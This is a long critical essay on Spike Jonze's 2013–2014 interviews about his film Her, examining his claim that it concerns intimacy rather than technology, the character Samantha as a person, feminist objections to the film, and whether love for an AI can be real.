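# Spike Jonze on love, loneliness and intimacy with an AI in "Her"

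## The film and the interviews Jonze gave about it

Spike Jonze wrote and directed *Her* (2013), an American film about a lonely man who falls in love with an artificially intelligent operating system. He had already made three features, *Being John Malkovich* (1999), *Adaptation* (2002) and *Where the Wild Things Are* (2009), and many music videos, but *Her* was the first feature script he wrote alone. In interviews about the film from August 2013 to February 2014, he talked about loving an artificial mind as something a person might really do. The closest thing most people had to such a mind at the time was Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant.

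People other than film historians probably still read those interviews because companies went on to build companion chatbots, AI programs that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to *Her* on X when his company announced its GPT-4o model in 2024. OpenAI also gave its chatbot a new voice that allegedly copied, without her consent, the voice of Scarlett Johansson, who plays the AI in the film. Yildirim (2026) recounts both episodes in *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind 'Her,' Warns of 'Manipulative' AI Chatbot Design* and reports that Jonze now worries about the dangers of AI chatbots. Academics also still write about the film. Piaskowski (2025) argues in *Posthuman Love in Her and Ex Machina* that it exposes the limits of humanist definitions of love.

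### The plot

The film is set in a pleasant, sunny Los Angeles in the near future. Theodore Twombly (Joaquin Phoenix) works for BeautifulHandwrittenLetters.com, where he writes heartfelt letters for other people. He dictates them, and a computer makes them look handwritten. In one, he speaks as a woman writing to her husband after 50 years of marriage. His own wife, Catherine (Rooney Mara), wants a divorce, and he keeps putting off signing the papers.

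Then he buys an OS. An OS is normally an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer, but in *Her* it is a conscious, talking AI that a company sells as software. It has experiences of its own rather than only producing fitting replies, and Jonze made this part of the premise from the start. At a press conference transcribed in *Spike Jonze, Joaquin Phoenix, Amy Adams, Rooney Mara and Olivia Wilde* (Balfour, 2013), Jonze said that a primitive chatbot gave him the first idea for the film, and that he later imagined a man's relationship with an entity like it but with "a fully formed consciousness".

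Theodore's OS picks the name Samantha. She is curious and funny, and they talk constantly. She persuades him to go on a blind date, which goes well until the woman (Olivia Wilde) asks when she will see him again. He hesitates, and she insults him and leaves. Afterwards he and Samantha have sex, in words only, while the screen stays black for about a minute, according to a Time profile of Jonze. They become a couple. Theodore brings Samantha, through his earpiece and camera, on a double date with a human couple who treat her as a friend, according to the plot summary in Mapping Contemporary Cinema.

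When Theodore finally meets Catherine to sign the divorce papers and mentions Samantha, she is appalled that he is dating a computer and accuses him of being unable to handle real human emotions. Almost nobody else in the film objects, and a questioner at the press conference asked Jonze why. He answered, in Balfour's transcript, that a couple of other doubting characters might have been dropped along the way, and that Catherine "represented that part of the population". So the main case against the romance comes from an ex-wife in the middle of a divorce, who has her own reasons to be angry. The scene supports reading her either as the one person who sees clearly or as someone lashing out.

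Theodore is not the only person who has a bond with an OS. His old friend Amy (Amy Adams) splits from her husband after a trivial fight and forms a platonic friendship with the OS he leaves behind. When Theodore hears about it, he confesses that he is dating his own OS.

As Samantha changes, she tells Theodore that she is talking with thousands of other people at the same time and has fallen in love with hundreds of them. She insists that this makes her love for him stronger. Soon afterwards all the OSes leave together for a place she says he could not understand. Theodore writes a letter to Catherine, this time in his own voice, to apologise and thank her. Then he and Amy watch the sun rise from the roof of their building.

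### The press round

The publicity began on 8 August 2013 with a press release, the Film Society of Lincoln Center's *the World Premiere of Spike Jonze's HER* (2013), which named *Her* as the closing film of that year's New York Film Festival. The society's website ran an interview the same day, FilmLinc Daily's *Spike Jonze on "Her" Femininity and His Vision of the Future* (2013). The interviewer mentions having seen only the trailer, so the questions are general. Jonze said that, for all its high-concept ideas, *Her* was "mostly a relationship movie", a phrase he would use for the next six months. He meant a film about how two people try to be close. Uproxx's *Spike Jonze shows clips from new film 'Her'* covers a September event at the Toronto festival, where he showed clips and took questions about his career.

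The premiere followed on Saturday 12 October. That afternoon Jonze gave a press conference at the Walter Reade Theater with Phoenix, Adams, Mara and Wilde, which Balfour transcribed. Johansson was not there, according to the festival's account in FilmLinc.

The interviews became more frequent in December. Interview published *Spike Jonze* (2013), a conversation with the film director Nicole Holofcener, on 9 December. A week later Jonze talked to Audie Cornish of NPR, the American public radio network. GBH (2013), a public broadcaster in Boston, carried the piece on 16 December, two days before the film opened in six American cinemas. Moore (2013) interviewed him that same week for a newspaper syndicate in *Spike Jonze opens up about 'Her' — sort of*. The film went on wide release in the United States on 10 January 2014. Time's profile and Rotten Tomatoes' interview *Perchance to Electric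 Dream* (2014) also date from those weeks. The Rotten Tomatoes interviewer spent part of the conversation lying on a hotel bed while Jonze sprayed lavender mist.

Mottram (2014) explains in *Spike Jonze interview* that the distributor moved the UK release of *Her* from January to Valentine's Day. The British articles appeared in the weeks before the release, and Mottram's came out on 31 January. The List's *Director Spike Jonze on the Oscar-nominated Her* and a profile in The Herald both announced that the film was coming. On 11 February the film magazine Little White Lies published the most searching of the articles, *Spike Jonze* by Monks Kaufman (2014). Jonze's bad-tempered interview with the BBC programme Newsnight took place at about the time the film opened.

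By then the film had won a Golden Globe for its screenplay and the National Board of Review's prize for best picture of 2013. It also had five Oscar nominations, and in March it won for best original screenplay.

The publication dates are a little misleading. Mottram and The List both met Jonze in a London hotel when he had just come from the YouTube Music Awards in early November 2013. The Herald's writer says their interview took place before the Oscar nominations. The Rotten Tomatoes interview, published in January, describes autumn light in New York. Much of what Jonze seems to be saying in early 2014, looking back on a success, he therefore said in late 2013, before most of the public had seen the film. The order in which the interviews were published is not good evidence that he changed his mind.

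### How Jonze answers questions

Jonze does not like to explain his films. When Monks Kaufman asked what *Her* was about and why he had made it, he said he did not know if he could answer, "maybe because I never answer that". He added that a film is usually about many things and that an honest answer would be too personal. He apparently does have an answer, because a minute earlier he had told her that while he is making a film, he never wavers about what it is about to him. On a loud set with a hundred extras, he said, he will close his eyes to get back to it.

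Jonze was less reluctant with Rotten Tomatoes. Asked about one particular shot, he said he was "hesitant to wanna explain that much stuff", but immediately volunteered a fairly full account of what he thought the film was really about. He didn't answer a broader question about whether technology is a good thing as it progresses, saying that he had no good sound bite for that and had spent three years making a movie about it. He also refused to give Wired UK the film's "stance".

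Time's writer got a rule. Jonze announced that there were six questions he had answered too often, and that nobody could ask him those, or anything else to which the writer already knew the answer. The profile does not list the six. One of them was very likely about technology, since he told Holofcener in Interview that every interviewer asked him about it. (He did not keep to the rule for long. The same profile has him explaining the look of his future Los Angeles, which he had been explaining since August.)

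Jonze welcomed other people's interpretations of the film instead of offering his own, especially when they contradicted one another. He told Cornish that some viewers found it romantic and others sad, creepy or hopeful, and that he was happy to hear this because his own thoughts were contradictory. The full transcript of the interview is on the site of WFDD, a public radio station in North Carolina. He told The Herald that he had no message to send and that "whatever your reaction is, is perfect." When Holofcener said she gathered from the film that he had strong feelings about whether technology had made the world better or worse, he replied that his feelings were contradictory and that maybe her comment had more to do with her own reaction to the film. She agreed. His most quotable line, that all of a million theories are right, deserves the least weight because he said it to Rotten Tomatoes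 as a joke about the film's title.

Jonze did push back at times in interviews, although if every reaction to the film is perfect, his own reading has no special authority and the interviews are no guide to its meaning. When Cornish asked him about the film's ideas about people and machines, he complained that such intellectual questions were only half the story and that she was "editing half of your reaction out". He wanted to know whether she had found it emotional. *Emily Maitlis tweets her anger after 'Newsnight' grilling* (Merrick, 2014) reports that he repeatedly asked Maitlis, the programme's presenter, much the same question. He seems to have accepted that some viewers found the film bleak or frightening, but he objected when someone discussed it as though it had not made them feel anything.

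Jonze also often turned questions back on his interviewers. When Monks Kaufman suggested that everyone who loves in *Her* is mad, he asked what that had made her think. Cornish protested that he was now interviewing her. When she asked whether he meant the letter-writing business to be cheerful, he said, "No. I'm not saying anything," and offered her a hug. As a result, a fair number of the ideas in these interviews come from the interviewer, and Jonze only agrees that they are interesting. A "yes" or "I love that" from him is weak evidence of what he thinks compared with a statement he volunteers.

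No single character's lines can be treated as Jonze's opinion. Theodore is the obvious candidate, but Jonze rejected that idea more than once. He told The Herald that he had written himself into all the characters, and that this might be the way to avoid a one-sided film. He told Moore, "So I am Theodore. But also Samantha. And everybody else," which would make Catherine's contempt for the romance his as well.

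A smaller difficulty is that reporters worded their accounts of the October press conference differently. Jonze said there that someone had asked him whether his future was a utopia or a dystopia. In Balfour's transcript, that person is the architect Liz Diller. In The Playlist's *NYFF*, the question comes from "futurists", and in Time's version of what seems to be the same story, it comes from a set designer. FilmLinc also reports Jonze saying he was being vague on purpose when he explained why he would rather not discuss replacing the first actress to voice Samantha, a remark Balfour leaves out. These differences don't change the gist, but an argument should not depend on one word of his unless the word appears in more than one source or in a broadcast transcript like NPR's.

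In most of the interviews, Jonze is guarded about the film's meaning and his own life but talks freely about who the characters are and what they want from each other. The Playlist remarks that he would hardly comment on the recasting but was happy to talk about Samantha herself. He gave only a partial account of why he wrote the film, telling Cornish that he had been thinking about the way people live with technology, but that "more so" he was "trying to understand relationships and myself in relationships".

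## Jonze's claim that the film is about intimacy, not technology

Jonze gave Rotten Tomatoes his fullest account of what *Her* is about. "Our relationship with technology is kind of the setting for the movie," he said. He saw its subject as people's need for intimacy and the limitations within them that keep them from it, even though it may be what they need most. He called this loneliness and longing "timeless things" and the parts about technology "just the modern set of complications".

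Jonze told Cornish much the same. In the transcript at WFDD, he grants that the present has its own challenges but adds that what he is talking about "has probably existed as long as we've existed". In a longer version of Moore's interview on the critic's own site, Roger's Movie Nation, Jonze says that people have always found ways to hide from each other and that only the technology changes.

The strongest version of Jonze's claim is that phones and operating systems give Theodore a new place to hide but aren't why he hides. The plot mostly supports this. His marriage had failed before he bought Samantha, and his own hesitation ruins the blind date.

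Jonze made this claim more strongly in some interviews than in others. In August 2013 he called the film "mostly a relationship movie", which leaves some room for technology. He told The List that he was "certainly writing about our relationship with technology", but really about people's relationships with each other and with themselves. His answer to Wired UK was "It was both." He was firmer with The New York Times, saying that technology brings people closer in some ways and separates them in others, "and that's not what this movie is about" (quoted in The Ringer's *How Prophetic Was 'Her'?*, 2023). He denied it most flatly on Newsnight in February 2014, when he said that *Her* was not about technology and society and was "not a commentary on that".

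Jonze took both positions in one answer to Moore. "It's not about technology," he said, and then corrected himself: "It is, obviously, 'about' technology. Just not to me." His denial on Newsnight was also qualified, beginning with the words "To me". He told Moore that a relationship with an operating system was such a big idea that he worried it would overwhelm what the film was really about. That worry probably explains most of the variation in his answers. He played down the technology when an interviewer led with the software, and could concede more when nobody was reducing the film to its premise.

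Jonze's accounts are also slightly inconsistent about when the relationship became the subject. In The Guardian's *Spike Jonze on Jackass, Scarlett Johansson's erotic voice and techno love* (2013), he says he "always wanted" to make a moving relationship movie. He told Mottram that he realised this while writing. The Los Angeles Times' *Oscars 2014* (2014) has the most believable version because it includes both ideas. The idea of a man and an AI program came first, about ten years earlier, and he began to think about it more deeply about five years later. He said he probably wouldn't have kept developing it if it had stopped at the man and the program.

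### Loneliness in a comfortable city

Jonze and his production designer, K.K. Barrett, made their future Los Angeles pleasant on purpose. He told FilmLinc Daily that the real world was already heading that way, and that "even McDonald's uses nice wood now". He gave The Guardian the example of the Nike website, where customers could choose the fabrics and colours of their shoes. But a person in this city can still feel isolated. He told the Australian broadcaster SBS, in a piece titled *Her*, that everything comes easily to people now and that the remaining loneliness makes life "that much more painful".

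Jonze doesn't say why comfort should make loneliness worse. Presumably Theodore, with his good job and nice apartment, can't blame his surroundings the way a lonely person in a harder place could. This is a good reason for the sunny design, and it also fits the claim about causes, since Jonze has removed most outside explanations for Theodore's unhappiness.

Jonze told Holofcener in Interview magazine that he often checked his phone for texts, wondering things like "Is anyone thinking about me? Does anyone love me?" He described the little flip of the wrist people use to check a face-down phone for messages, and guessed that they had only developed the muscle for it in the last five or eight years. He said he was proud of himself when he left the phone in the car during dinner, which Holofcener found sad. The wrist flip clearly illustrates his distinction between intimacy and technology,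 because it is a new habit that serves an old wish to know that somebody loves you.

He went a good deal further in TechRadar's *Him and Her* (2014). There he gave a rough history of the last 10,000 years, in which life got faster with farming, villages and towns, then exponentially faster in the last ten years, while human psychology could not have kept up. People used to have elders, priests or a witch doctor to talk to, he said, a whole support system, and "now we have our iPhone". To succeed, a person had to answer 150 emails a day and was never really off. He thought that technology should offer people ways to take care of themselves as well as information, and he expected them to seek more balance as it took up more of their lives. (He didn't use Siri.)

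This is hard to reconcile with what he told Cornish and Moore. If villagers had support that people with iPhones lack, then modern life is one of the causes of loneliness. The two views are consistent only if the need for closeness and the fear of it stay the same while the help available from outside gets worse. He may well think this, but then technology is more than the film's setting, because it has contributed to the loss of that help. He offered no evidence that people in villages were less lonely, and it would be unwise to rely much on a passing remark about witch doctors.

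### Cornish and Maitlis

Cornish began her questions about the film's ideas by telling Jonze that she had understood it as a love story "in a very visceral way". She then asked whether he saw a change in how people relate to machines. He said there was no simple answer and talked about the yearning to connect. She said that everyone in the film seemed lonely, and he replied that he liked hearing what the film was to her. When she said its future seemed close, he asked what she meant.

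The interviewer said she had seen the film twice, the second time with a group. Her husband had expected the machines to band together like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Others found it eerie and a little depressing that people might fall in love with their operating systems. Jonze asked whether the film had been emotional for her, and when she said yes, he asked in what way. She protested, he objected that she was being intellectual, and she replied that this was her job. She told him she didn't want to get emotional. He asked why, then complained that she was editing out half of her reaction.

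She agreed that she was. She said the film had moved her so much that all the questions she really wanted to ask were about Jonze being in love, and offered to ask those instead. She asked whether he had been in a long-distance relationship like the one in the film. "Yeah," he said, adding that he had been thinking about these things and had tried to write about them. His complaint was a bit unfair to Cornish, who had mentioned the love story before the machines, and he said very little when she did ask him about love.

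The Newsnight interview of Friday 14 February 2014 went worse. Maitlis asked Jonze to explain to viewers the idea of falling in love with your software, and he asked whether she had seen the movie. According to Jezebel's *Watch Spike Jonze Get Really Whiney in This Interview About Her*, he then said that her introduction was all about falling in love with software, "which really the movie isn't about", and that he wondered what she had felt while watching it. She kept returning to the premise. At one point she asked whether this was just a film about a man falling for his assistant, according to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Spike Jonze Wants To Know If This Interviewer Was Moved By HER* (2014).

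Jonze kept asking his interviewer whether the film had moved her. "Don't avoid this question," he said, and she finally answered, "I was moved by it." When he asked what had moved her, she replied, according to Merrick, that the audience wanted to hear from him, not her. The exchange lasted about four minutes, and that night she gave a much harsher verdict on Twitter.

Jezebel faulted both of them, Jonze for his annoyance and Maitlis for sticking to the software. Birth.Movies.Death. thought her questions had forced him into an eloquent account of why the film works. That view has some merit, because in the middle of the quarrel he said that *Her* was about "finding intimacy with somebody else, outside of yourself", which is more exact than "a relationship movie" and gives Samantha a definite role as the somebody else. His own questions to Maitlis were weaker. Even if she had wept throughout,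 that would show that the love story worked on her, but not that the film isn't about technology, since a film about technology can make people cry too.

### The case that it is about technology

Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* allowed that Maitlis might have missed the point, but called it "a little naïve" to insist that the film had nothing to say about technology and society. Bustle's *Spike Jones Is Offended by Reporter's 'Her' Question, But He Shouldn't Be* defended her on the ground that the marketing had put the futuristic premise at the front. (It had also sold *Her* as "A Spike Jonze Love Story", so the marketing doesn't settle much.)

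If Jonze meant that nothing in the film bears on technology, Grantland is plainly right, and Jonze's other interviews support it. He told Cornish, for example, that the film touches on all the themes of modern life she had raised. The reviewer in Film Comment shares Jonze's view of the subject, considering *Her* a parable about what loneliness does to people, but remarks that the premise invites grand pronouncements about man and technology and that Jonze "plays up" the invitation.

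Some academics focus mainly on the technology. Murphy's *You Feel Real to Me, Samantha* uses the film as a case study in whether an artificial being needs a body, or at least some physical form, to communicate with people. Flisfeder and Burnham (2017) open *Love and Sex in the Age of Capitalist Realism* by asking whether *Her* is about infatuation with gadgets or is an old-fashioned love story. They use psychoanalytic theory to consider both readings, and conclude that the problems of digital relationships in the film are the problems of all relationships. Jonze could accept that conclusion, though probably not their view that the love story is a fantasy people need because real relationships never quite work.

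Sam Altman's reading of the film has had the largest consequences. In September 2023 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, asked him on stage for his favourite film about AI. Altman chose *Her* and called its idea of a conversational interface "incredibly prophetic", according to Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. BGR's *Sam Altman's lawyers probably wish this video clip of him raving* quotes him more fully as saying that the film "certainly more than a little bit inspired us". He said that *Her* had foreseen everyone having a personal agent and talking to it, while most films had imagined AI as robots shooting at people.

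This is a fair judgment about prediction, and it doesn't contradict Jonze, who had told Rotten Tomatoes that he wasn't trying to predict the future. A writer can get the setting right while caring about something else. But Film Stories' *Her* complains that Altman treats a film about people as a pitch for a product and overlooks the eerie crowd scenes, in which everybody mutters into an earpiece and nobody makes eye contact. This complaint is good but awkward for Jonze's claim that the film is about intimacy, not technology, because those scenes are about as close as the film gets to commenting on technology and society.

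### If Samantha were a woman in another city

One way to test the distinction between setting and subject is to imagine the story without the AI, as Cornish's question about long-distance love already suggests. Samantha could instead be a woman in Buenos Aires who talks to Theodore all day through his earpiece and sees what his phone's camera sees.

Much of the film would still work if Samantha were a human girlfriend Theodore never met in person. They could still talk in bed, have sex through words and go on a double date, and she could still write piano music about being on the beach with him. Theodore's divorce and his last letter to Catherine don't depend on Samantha being an OS. Catherine's charge that he always wanted a wife "without the challenges of actually dealing with anything real" would apply nearly as well to such a relationship. Theodore tells Amy that he turns Samantha on,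 "unless she's faking it", a doubt people had about each other long before computers. Early in the film, he tries phone sex with a human stranger who wants him to pretend to strangle her with a dead cat, and she seems much more distant from him than Samantha does in the first half.

One scene would still work, though less well, with the woman in Buenos Aires in Samantha's place. Samantha arranges for a woman, Isabella, to stand in for her body, and the evening is a painful failure. The woman in Buenos Aires could do the same, but she could also fly to see Theodore herself.

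The beginning and end of the story wouldn't work if Samantha were human. Theodore gets her by installing a product. The software asks him whether he wants a male or female voice and how he gets on with his mother, then creates a companion for him within seconds. The Ringer attributes her cheerfulness, her praise and her unprompted tidying of his inbox to programming. Nobody meets a human girlfriend this way, and buying one would be a crime. At the end, a human woman might well outgrow Theodore and leave him, but she wouldn't be in love with hundreds of others at once, and everyone else's girlfriend wouldn't leave on the same day.

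Changing a story's setting always removes some details, but removing Theodore's ownership of Samantha would change their relationship. Muredda, in *No(body) Does it Better*, points out that Jonze never shows Theodore buying the OS and gives no sense of the company that presumably profits from Samantha. That could be because the technology business didn't interest Jonze, as he would say, but it also makes it much easier to see the two as an ordinary couple. Jonze's claim holds up well for Theodore, whose fears would be the same with anyone, but less well for Samantha, because no human girlfriend could be in her position.

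Jonze was still making the claim in June 2026, at a conference held by the software company Replit. Yildirim reports that he described how awkward it was when people complimented him on Samantha's "incredible user interface". He said the film was less about technology than about relationships and intimacy, so he had wanted the audience to feel that she had autonomy, unlike the chatbots he went on to criticise. By that reasoning, the technology does matter to the love story, because Theodore can only be close to Samantha if she is the kind of OS that could turn him down.

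## Samantha as a person with her own wants and growth

OSes in *Her* can turn people down. In Jonze's screenplay, Amy knows a man who keeps hitting on his OS and getting nowhere, and a woman at her office is dating an OS that belongs to somebody else. (The screenplay carries a 2011 copyright date and Jonze kept rewriting dialogue while he edited, so its wording may differ from the film's in places.)

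In August 2013, Jonze described Samantha as one of two equals, telling FilmLinc Daily that he had tried to write the romance with "each person's wants, needs, and fears". He allowed for differences and limitations arising from the lovers' circumstances, but he called them both persons. His characters are less sure that Samantha is a person. Theodore tells Catherine that Samantha is "her own person" and doesn't just do whatever he wants. But in a fight soon afterwards, he tells Samantha that she isn't a person, and she angrily answers that she knows.

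### Writing and casting the part

Jonze gave the same account of the character at least three times. In Balfour's transcript of the October press conference, he said that Samantha is brand new to the world, "like a child that hasn't learned any insecurities", and that painful experiences then teach her to doubt herself. In Contention's *'Her' Q&A* (2013) reports that he told an AFI Fest audience much the same a month later, adding that people learn their self-doubts too. He always remembered this as the point at which Scarlett Johansson realised how hard the role would be, because she had to play someone who starts with no fears and then acquires them.

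Olivia Wilde had just told the press conference that Samantha is a romantic ideal because she has no baggage, and that baggage is the difference between a human and an AI. But if Samantha picks up baggage as she goes along, as Jonze answered, she differs from Wilde's character, the wounded blind date, mainly in having had less time to get hurt.

Before Johansson took the role, the British actress Samantha Morton played Samantha during filming from a black plywood box on the set, 4-by-4 (presumably feet) according to Time. Jonze wanted Morton and Phoenix physically apart, SBS reports, and they talked through earpieces. He told Monks Kaufman that they filmed the scenes as a love story whose lovers happened to be in different rooms, not like a special effects movie. He also said it was a coincidence that the character and Morton shared a first name.

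Once he began editing, Jonze decided that what he and Morton had made wasn't what the character needed. In a statement quoted in /Film's *Scarlett Johansson Replaces Samantha Morton In Spike Jonze's 'Her'*, he attributed this to his usual way of discovering what a film is, which he admitted was "not-quite-painless-for-everyone-involved". He didn't explain what had been missing. Morton was an old friend, and by his account in The List she told him to do what the film needed.

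Jonze had hoped to replace Morton with an unknown actress, or one willing to go uncredited, so that the audience wouldn't picture a particular woman, but then he liked Johansson. They recorded for months. Jonze told Interview that sometimes Phoenix came to the studio to play his side of the scenes for her, and other times Jonze read it himself or she worked to the finished picture. On screen, Phoenix is often still listening to Morton, though the audience never hears her.

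Jonze told Cornish that the voice mattered so much because the film was a "two-hander", a drama for two actors. Viewers had to fall in love with both characters for it to work as a love story, he said in WFDD's transcript. An audience can believe that Theodore loves his software and still feel only pity for him. If viewers love Samantha too, they have some reason to care what she wants, including when she wants to leave.

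### How she changes

In the screenplay, Samantha takes a fraction of a second to read a book of 180,000 baby names and name herself. She tells Theodore that her ability to grow through experience makes her who she is. She is cheerful about nearly everything. Then one morning she asks why he still hasn't divorced Catherine, and he snaps that she doesn't know what it's like to lose someone.

Samantha and Theodore both apologise, but she later admits that she kept going over the remark and had come to remember it as a sign that something was wrong with her. The exchange illustrates Jonze's advice to Johansson precisely. Theodore was tired and a little unkind for a second, and Samantha came away feeling inferior.

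Much of Samantha's self-doubt is about not having a body. Early on she confesses to Theodore, very embarrassed, that while they were out walking she imagined having a body, with an itch on her back for him to scratch. When he plans to meet Catherine, Samantha points out that Catherine has a body. She joins a physics book club and consoles herself with the thought that she and Theodore are both made of matter that is 13 billion years old.

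After the lunch with Catherine, Theodore goes quiet and he and Samantha stop having sex. Samantha blames this on not having a body and finds a surrogate, Isabella, who wants no money and likes the idea of their relationship. Theodore says the plan makes him uncomfortable, but Samantha presses him, saying "I want this," and he gives in.

The evening fails when Theodore sees Isabella's lip quiver and can't go on pretending that she is Samantha. Afterwards, on the kerb, he asks Samantha why she sighs when she doesn't need oxygen. They fight, he says she isn't a person, and she hangs up on him. When they make up, she tells him she will stop trying to be anything other than who she is. By the time they go on a picnic on Catalina Island with Theodore's colleague Paul and his girlfriend, she is glad to have no body, because she can be everywhere at once and isn't stuck inside something that will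 die. Her human friends are embarrassed, and she apologises.

Samantha at first wants a body largely because the other women in Theodore's life have one. She grows once she stops comparing herself to them, and her interests then lead her away from him.

### Alan Watts and the 641 others

Samantha's new interests include the philosopher Alan Watts, who died in the 1970s. In the film, a group of OSes has built a new version of him from his writings, and Samantha introduces this version to Theodore. She says she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling, but Watts tells her that nobody is the same as they were a moment ago and that trying to be is too painful. Then she asks if Theodore minds her talking to Watts without words, and he goes for a walk in the snow.

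Time's writer, who discussed Watts with Jonze, says a key tenet of the film is that a false belief in permanence causes pain. Theodore has already faced this problem in his marriage. He tells Samantha that the hard part was growing without growing apart, "or changing without it scaring the other person". Watts's idea comforts the person who is changing more than the one left behind, and Theodore doesn't accept it until his last letter to Catherine, in which he sends her love, whatever she becomes.

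Theodore panics when his device can't find Samantha, and he runs through the streets until she calls. She had shut down to install an upgrade that lets the OSes run without matter. He asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others, including people and OSes. She is in love with 641 of them. This began in the last few weeks, and she hadn't known how to tell him. Theodore used to behave in much the same way with his ex-wife, Catherine.

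According to the religion website Patheos, Samantha may be as present in each of her conversations as a human is in one. Theodore wants her exclusive attention, though, and he gets it just once more, in their last conversation, when she says she is talking only to him. She compares their life to a book she loves but can no longer live in, and asks him to let her go.

### The feminist objection

After the Newsnight interview, Maitlis tweeted that *Her* was a "Sad, male fetish fantasy of disembodied female who does his bidding". /Film's *VOTD* (2014) reprints this alongside her milder tweets, in which she praised the acting and said she would see the film.

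"Does his bidding" fairly describes Samantha's first days, when she sorts Theodore's emails and proofreads his letters, but it doesn't fit once she overrules him about Isabella and later leaves him. Birth.Movies.Death. found it hard to understand how anyone could see a male power fantasy in the film. But a fantasy woman can have plenty of initiative, as long as she uses it for the man's benefit. Samantha does this when she sends Theodore's letters to a publisher without asking him, and the publisher loves them.

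Slate (2014) states the objection better. Its critic found no convincing woman in the film whose inner life and sexuality exist independently of Theodore or of male viewers, and thought the human women were also foils for his emotional story. Women in Theology's *The Film Her* (2014) first concedes that Samantha names herself, keeps some thoughts private and, when Theodore says he can't commit, reminds him that she was talking about what *she* wanted. The reviewer still saw "the same old sexism" in a subtle form, and was tired of men explaining that such a delicate film had risen above sexism.

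Other critics object to how Samantha enters the story. The Take, which reads her as a heroine, says she begins as a commodity and is "completely his". Rothman (2023), in *Romancing the Robot*, places her among female AIs in films whose lives are dictated by the men who make or own them. That is true of Samantha only at the start of the film. Overthinking It's *She, Her, Hers* (2014) asks why the title isn't *She*, since "her" is grammatically an object. Jonze told Rotten Tomatoes that nobody had ever asked him about the title, and he didn't explain it.

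In *On Loving 'Her' … and Why It's Not Easy*, Knisely admired the film but was troubled that only men seem to have crises of the soul in the culture's imagination. Samantha is a partial exception, because she worries that her feelings may be just programming and then gets angry with herself for being hurt by the thought.

Asked at the press conference why Samantha has no image, Jonze said he liked her existing "more in the ether" and in Theodore's heart and psyche. Wilde added that without one, "she becomes whatever you want her to become". Her remark could also summarize Slate's complaint, but Wilde was praising the choice for its effect on the audience, and viewers can invent Samantha's face without inventing her wishes. Johansson's fame limits even that freedom because, as Film Comment points out, her voice brings to mind her other roles.

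Jonze's own remark is less damaging to the idea of Samantha as a person than it sounds, because he explained to SBS that love and relationships already take place largely in people's heads. This is also true of Theodore's relationship with Catherine, since he still has imaginary arguments with her. But the remark still makes Samantha more dependent on Theodore's mind than a being with her own wants and fears should be.

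Jonze's wish for the film to feel feminine doesn't settle much either. He told FilmLinc Daily how pleased he was when someone called it a woman's film made by a man, and said he had hired the cinematographer Hoyte van Hoytema partly for his feminine sensibility. By this he meant sensitivity, but a film can portray a man's feelings very sensitively and still give little attention to a woman's.

Samantha's departure is much better evidence for Jonze. She still loves Theodore and he begs her to stop changing, but she leaves anyway, which a woman who existed only to please him would not do. Slate's critic could reply that even her leaving serves Theodore's story, since losing her leads him to apologise to Catherine. PopMatters' *‘Her’ and Masculinity in the Post-Digital Age* questions whether he has learned even that much, and argues that his preconceptions about women remain after Samantha leaves.

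The objection is strongest when it concerns what Jonze leaves out. In the screenplay, Samantha never speaks unless Theodore is there to hear her. Her book club, her work with the other OSes and her love for 641 others are all offscreen, and the audience learns of them when she tells him. She has a life of her own, but Jonze shows almost none of it. When Theodore asks where she is going, she says only that it would be hard to explain.

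## Whether the love is real, in the film and with actual chatbots

Samantha lives most of her life offscreen, so Theodore has little besides her word as evidence that she loves him. Jonze defended this kind of love in two interviews, attacking narrow definitions of love in one and pointing out in the other that nobody knows another person's mind.

### Harold, Maude and the leap of faith

Monks Kaufman asked Jonze whether a person could fall in love with somebody purely because of their perceived intelligence. "Of course, yeah," he said, adding that societies' definitions of love are limited and change. He thought it absurd that gay marriage didn't exist yet, although it was already legal in some countries and American states, and expected that in 100 years nobody would find it remarkable. He also cited one of his favourite love stories, the 1971 comedy *Harold and Maude*, in which a teenager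 loves a woman of 80. Jonze said this wasn't wrong, "because it's love."

Harold and Maude are a fair answer to someone who says Theodore shouldn't love an OS because people don't do that. People often call a couple unnatural when they only mean that they aren't used to seeing one like it. But people who disapproved of Harold and Maude, or of two men marrying, didn't doubt that both partners had feelings. The more serious doubt about Samantha is whether she has feelings and can love Theodore back, and a society could come to accept them as a couple without ever finding out.

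Monks Kaufman had also asked only about falling in love, which one person can do alone. Theodore's feelings are real whatever Samantha is, just as people really fall in love with someone who is lying to them. When Seattle Weekly asked Jonze if the idea of falling in love with an OS was so far-fetched, he said that it might be absurd or science fiction, "but it actually means something". His answer has the same limit, because falling in love could mean a great deal to Theodore even if it meant nothing to Samantha.

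Jonze's other argument does concern the partner. He told Mottram that an intimate relationship requires "a leap of faith", because even after years you never really know how the other person sees or thinks about the world. "Our subjectivity is so completely our own," he said. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Each person has direct access only to their own experiences and has to work out other people's from what they say and do.

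The blind date is a good example of how people misread each other. In Balfour's transcript, Jonze says that he and Olivia Wilde made up stories in rehearsal about what her character really hears when Theodore is vague about seeing her again. He explains that people don't quite hear what the other person says, but "what you think they actually mean". If two humans can misread each other that badly, it seems unfair to demand that Samantha's mind be transparent.

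Theodore can't be certain that Samantha has a mind, and he couldn't be certain about Catherine either, but that doesn't make the two equally likely to have one. Catherine has a brain and body much like his, so when she cries he has good reason to think it feels to her roughly as crying feels to him. With Samantha he has only her conversation to go on, and although it is very good, inferring a mind from it is a bigger leap. Jonze's remark to Mottram was also about *how* a partner sees the world, which Theodore often failed to understand in his wife, though he presumably never doubted that she was thinking.

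### Catherine's doubt and Jollimore's

Jonze told the October press conference that Catherine speaks for the doubters, but she mostly attacks Theodore. He could be as bad with real emotions as she says even if Samantha had them.

Samantha herself raises the doubt about her mind, asking whether her feelings are real "or are they just programmed?", a line quoted in Film Comment. Theodore answers, "Well, you feel real to me, Samantha," according to Every's *Artificial Intimacy* (2022). His reply is kind, but it only describes his own feelings. His only other assurance came from the advertising, which described the product as a consciousness and "not just an operating system", according to The Verge Today.

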